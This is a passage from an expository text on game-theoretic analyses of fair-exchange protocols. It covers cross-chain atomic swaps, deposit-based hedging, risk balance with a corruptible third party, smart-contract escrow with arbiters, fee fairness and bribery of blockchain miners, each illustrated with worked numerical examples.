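Bob also has an option, because he can watch the price after Alice locks her coins and before he locks his own. Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs*, model both parties' decisions as a game and solve it backwards from the last move. Alice offers *P*\* of her coins for one of Bob's. Each values the coins they receive at a fraction α more if the swap succeeds, perhaps because they need the other currency or care about their reputation.

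Suppose that delay costs nothing and the price has no upward or downward trend. Alice then completes the swap if

(1 + α)*P* > *P*\*

where *P* is the current price of Bob's coin, measured in hers. With an agreed rate of 2 and α = 0.3, she quits if the price falls to about 1.54 or below. Bob can foresee this. He stays out if the price is high, because he would rather keep his coin, but also if it is very low, because he expects Alice to quit.

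In the full model, with a starting price of 2 and strongly fluctuating prices, Alice starts the swap only if the agreed rate is between 1.5 and 2.5. If either side's α is too small, the swap won't begin at any rate, so the protocol protects both sides from theft but doesn't guarantee that they can trade.

Deposits make success more likely. Suppose each side deposits an amount *Q*, and whoever quits forfeits it to the other. If we again ignore delay, Alice's condition becomes (1 + α)*P* > *P*\* − *Q*. With *Q* = 0.5, she continues as long as the price stays above about 1.15. But this requires a trustworthy service that watches both blockchains and decides who quit, and Xu and colleagues knew of none.

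*Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) uses no such service. A contract on one blockchain cannot read the other, so if Alice's coins go unclaimed, the contract that holds them cannot determine whether Bob never locked his or Alice never revealed *s*. An abort fee in ASW would face a similar problem, since the third party does not know whether Alice is aborting because Bob is silent or because the market has moved.

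In their solution, Alice deposits *p*_A + *p*_B and Bob deposits *p*_B before either locks any coins for the swap itself.

| What happens | Alice's deposit | Bob's deposit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| both finish | returns to Alice | returns to Bob | nobody pays |
| Bob quits after Alice has locked her coins | returns to Alice | goes to Alice | Bob pays *p*_B |
| Alice quits after Bob has locked his coins | goes to Bob | goes to Alice | Alice pays *p*_A |

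Bob's deposit goes to Alice whenever her coins go unclaimed, even if she is at fault. Her deposit is larger so that it can offset his loss in that case.

The deposits can get stuck as well, since one person has to pay in first. Xue and Herlihy therefore protect large deposits with smaller ones. If each side swaps coins worth $1,000,000 and both accept premiums of 1%, the first of three rounds of deposits starts with a deposit of $4. Whoever makes it is still unprotected, and Xue and Herlihy think nobody can remove this risk.

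The method extends to a broker who owns nothing. In one example, Alice buys tickets from Bob for 100 coins and sells them to Carol for 101, using Carol's money. If Bob never supplies the tickets, Carol's coins are stuck, and Alice owes her a premium for failing to deliver. Bob must therefore compensate them both. If everyone trades with everyone else, the deposits grow exponentially with the number of people, although extra rounds of small deposits reduce this to linear growth.

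### A third party that either signer can corrupt

Charging the broker for her option in ASW would require a third party that collects the premium honestly. Jamroga and colleagues asked who must want a fair outcome if the third party might stop working. In *Risk Balance in Exchange Protocols*, Torabi Dashti and Wang (2007) instead assume that either signer can bribe the third party.

Each signer values their own item at *g* and the other's at ρ*g*, with ρ > 1. If Bob corrupts the third party, Alice loses something worth *a* to her and ρ*a* to him. If Alice corrupts it, Bob loses something worth *b* to him and ρ*b* to her. Corrupting the third party costs either signer *c*, and both can do it at once, for instance by exploiting the same flaw in its software. The last two columns use ρ = 2, *g* = 10 and *c* = 6.

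| Alice | Bob | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Unbalanced: *a* = 2, *b* = 10 | Balanced: *a* = *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | (ρ − 1)*g*, (ρ − 1)*g* | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| honest | corrupts | −*a*, ρ*a* − *c* | −2, −2 | −10, 14 |
| corrupts | honest | ρ*b* − *c*, −*b* | 14, −10 | 14, −10 |
| corrupts | corrupts | ρ*b* − *a* − *c*, ρ*a* − *b* − *c* | 12, −12 | 4, 4 |

In the unbalanced case, Alice does better by corrupting the third party whatever Bob does. Bob's best reply is to stay honest, since he loses 10 if he does and 12 if he corrupts it too. The only equilibrium therefore gives Alice 14 and Bob −10, a difference of 24. In the balanced case, corruption is the better choice for both, and each gets 4.

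Torabi Dashti and Wang call a protocol risk-balanced if

|*a* − *b*| < (1 − 1/ρ)*g*

and prove that the game then has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and that in every such equilibrium the signers' payoffs differ by less than (ρ − 1/ρ)*g*. With the numbers above, the risks must differ by less than 5, and the payoffs then differ by less than 15. This bound does not depend on *c*, so it holds however easy the third party is to corrupt.

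The main step of the proof rules out an equilibrium in which only one signer corrupts the third party. Suppose only Bob does. He must gain at least as much as he would from an honest exchange, so ρ*a* − *c* ≥ (ρ − 1)*g*. Alice must have no reason to retaliate, so *c* ≥ ρ*b*. Together these imply *a* − *b* ≥ (1 − 1/ρ)*g*, which contradicts the condition. So in equilibrium either both signers are honest and their payoffs are equal, or both corrupt the third party and their payoffs differ by (ρ + 1)|*a* − *b*|, which is below the bound.

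Balance does not keep the signers honest. In the balanced example, each gets 4 instead of the 10 they would get from an honest exchange. Reducing the risks would help more than equalising them. If *a* and *b* were both 2, corruption would cost 6 and bring in only 4, so both signers would stay honest.

The theorem also relies on equal costs of corruption. Suppose *a* = *b* = 10, but corrupting the third party costs Alice 25 and Bob only 6, perhaps because he knows someone who works there. Alice stays honest, because retaliating would lower her payoff from −10 to −15. Bob gets 14, so the difference between their payoffs is again 24, although the risks are balanced.

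In ASW, either signer can lose a whole signature if the opponent controls the third party. If we treat this as *a* = *b* = *g*, ASW counts as balanced. The third party signs its replies, so contradictory replies can expose it, which should raise the cost of corrupting it.

Torabi Dashti and Wang's example is a protocol for finding out whether two people know the same secret. Alice sends the third party a hash of her secret, and Bob sends hashes of all the secrets he knows. If Alice corrupts the third party, she can test as many guesses as she likes against Bob's list, while Bob can learn only about the one secret she submitted. Torabi Dashti and Wang balance the protocol by making the hashes depend on a key that only Bob has, so Alice needs his help to test each secret.

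### A program instead of a third party

A smart contract can replace the third party in some exchanges. Its code is public, and a bribe cannot make it break its rules. But it can act only on what it can check, which excludes events such as the arrival of a parcel.

*Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) describes a simple escrow for physical goods. For an item priced at 100, the buyer and the seller each deposit 200. Once the buyer confirms delivery, he can withdraw 100 and the seller 300. If he never confirms, all 400 stay in the contract, so a buyer who has received the item has a reason to confirm.

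A buyer who has received nothing has the same reason to confirm, because refusing punishes the seller but also costs him 100. If the seller expects him to care only about money, she can send nothing and still collect 300. Honest trade is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on the buyer's empty threat to refuse, as in the example of Alice's lawsuit. An angry buyer might well refuse anyway, which would make the threat credible.

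In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) makes the threat credible by adding an arbiter who acts only in disputes. The buyer puts the price *x* into the contract. If he says the item never came, he adds a wager λ. If the seller gives up, the buyer gets everything back. If she contests the claim, she adds a wager of her own and the arbiter decides, with probability γ of being wrong. The winner receives *x* + λ, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

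The wager has to satisfy two conditions. An honest seller must be willing to contest a false claim, so her expected gain must exceed her expected loss: *x*(1 − γ) > λγ. A dishonest seller must prefer to give up, so *x*γ < λ(1 − γ). Together they require

*x*γ/(1 − γ) < λ < *x*(1 − γ)/γ

With a price of 100 and an arbiter who is wrong 20% of the time, the wager must be between 25 and 400. If it is smaller, a dishonest seller has reason to gamble on the arbiter's mistakes, and if it is larger, an honest seller has reason to give up. If the arbiter is wrong 40% of the time, the range shrinks to 67–150. At 50% no wager works, because the arbiter is no better than a coin toss.

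Schwartzbach proves that with a suitable wager, honest behaviour is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. He recommends a wager equal to the price. With the 20% arbiter, contesting is then worth 60 to an honest seller and costs a dishonest one 60, so a motive that the payoffs omit would have to be worth more than 60 to her to change either decision. The margin is smaller when she decides whether to ship. If she never ships and never contests the refund, she gives up only her profit on the sale, so a spiteful seller could still waste the buyer's time at little cost.

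### Deposits for signatures

Signatures are easier to handle than parcels because a program can check them. *Strategic Reasoning for BitML Smart Contracts* (Bellomarini, Favorito and Galano, 2024) analyses a Bitcoin contract for exchanging secrets. Alice and Bob each deposit one bitcoin and commit to a secret. If Alice does not reveal hers by the first deadline, Bob can take both deposits. If she does but Bob does not reveal his by the second deadline, she can take both. If both reveal their secrets, each gets their own deposit back.

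Suppose that each secret completes its owner's signature, as *x* and *y* do in ASW, and that Bob loses a deposit *d* if he keeps his secret after Alice has revealed hers. With the payoffs of the two-message exchange, he then gets 2 by revealing his secret and 3 − *d* by keeping it, so he reveals it if *d* is greater than 1. If one unit of payoff is worth 1,000 euros, his deposit must exceed 1,000 euros. The designer still has to know roughly how much Bob would gain by cheating. A large deposit covers a wide range of cases, but it ties up money that an honest Bob could use elsewhere.

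Bellomarini and colleagues translate such contracts into games and check them with ATL\*, an extension of ATL. They use one formula to express that if Alice has no valid secret and the deadline has passed, Bob has a strategy that gets him both deposits without revealing his own secret. Unlike Mocha, their method does not let a player's strategy depend on information the player lacks, such as another player's secret. No program can check every ATL\* formula on every game when players have limited information and perfect memory, but Bellomarini and colleagues prove that a program can do so for these contracts if the contract's conditions do not depend on the secrets' values. They had not yet built a tool for this, and they leave players who pursue their own payoffs to future work.

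Their other example is an escrow with a mediator. Alice deposits one bitcoin to pay Bob. Either of them can release it to the other, or call a mediator, who keeps a tenth and decides who gets the rest. No participant can take the money alone, but any two can together. This prevents one person from freezing the money, but Bob could bribe the mediator to award it to him.

### Who pays the fees when the other side leaves

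FairSwap, a protocol for selling data on the public Ethereum blockchain, requires the seller to begin by paying a fee to publish a contract. Lohr, Skiba and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory*, put this fee at about $349 in December 2021. If the buyer then disappears, the exchange is fair in the usual sense because neither side has the other's item, but the seller has lost $349 and the buyer has lost nothing. Users of a public blockchain can take new names, so the same person could do this ten times and cost the seller almost $3,500.

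Lohr and colleagues call a protocol cost-fair for Alice if she can follow the rules and avoid an overall loss, counting fees and compensation, whatever Bob does. They prove that this is impossible if Alice has to start the exchange, every step costs something and Bob can leave at any time. If Bob leaves before doing anything, Alice has paid at least one fee and received nothing for it. Compensation can come only from deposits, and Bob has not made one, so she can get back at most her own deposit and still loses the fee.

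Requiring Bob to deposit first only reverses the problem, because he then pays the first fee. A deposit by the first signer can protect the second, but the first signer cannot be protected this way. Xue and Herlihy's first depositor is equally unprotected, though a designer can again reduce the loss, for example by making the first step cheap. On a private blockchain, the operators could make deposits free or compensate the victim themselves.

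### Bribing the people who maintain the ledger

Schwartzbach assumes that nobody can corrupt the blockchain. But the ledger grows in batches called blocks, and the people who produce them, often called miners, choose which requests to include. Chung, Masserova and colleagues point out that users can bribe miners to help them cheat, which makes the usual contracts for atomic swaps completely insecure.

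Suppose Alice submits *s* to claim Bob's coins. Her request is public before any miner includes it, so Bob learns *s* immediately and uses it to take her coins. He also pays the miners of the second blockchain to ignore her request until the time limit expires. He then takes his own coins back, so Alice ends up with neither his coins nor hers.

Suppose each side's coins are worth 1,000, 100 blocks remain before the time limit, and Alice offers a fee of 5. If Bob bribes each miner separately, he has to beat her fee 100 times, which costs a little over 500. She can make this unprofitable by offering more than 10, because she needs only one block and he needs all of them. But if the miners can all sign a binding side contract with Bob, they give up only one fee between them, so he can outbid her unless she offers close to 1,000. A shorter time limit makes Alice's option less valuable, but it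 also makes separate bribes cheaper because Bob has fewer blocks to buy.

Chung and colleagues presented a swap protocol, Rapidash, in 2025. They prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium even when users and miners can form coalitions through any binding side contracts, because no such coalition can profit by deviating. In a follow-up paper, *Fairness in the Wild* (2025), they note that this result assumes a closed system, in which the players respond only to the protocol's own incentives. A reward or bribe from outside can undermine the equilibrium. *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) is another attempt to deal with bribery.

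If a smart contract replaced the third party in ASW, a signer could bribe miners to control whether an abort or a resolve request came first, and so gain an advantage. The exchange would still be fair as long as some miner eventually included each request. The Gradual Commitment Protocol would limit the effect of such a bribe.
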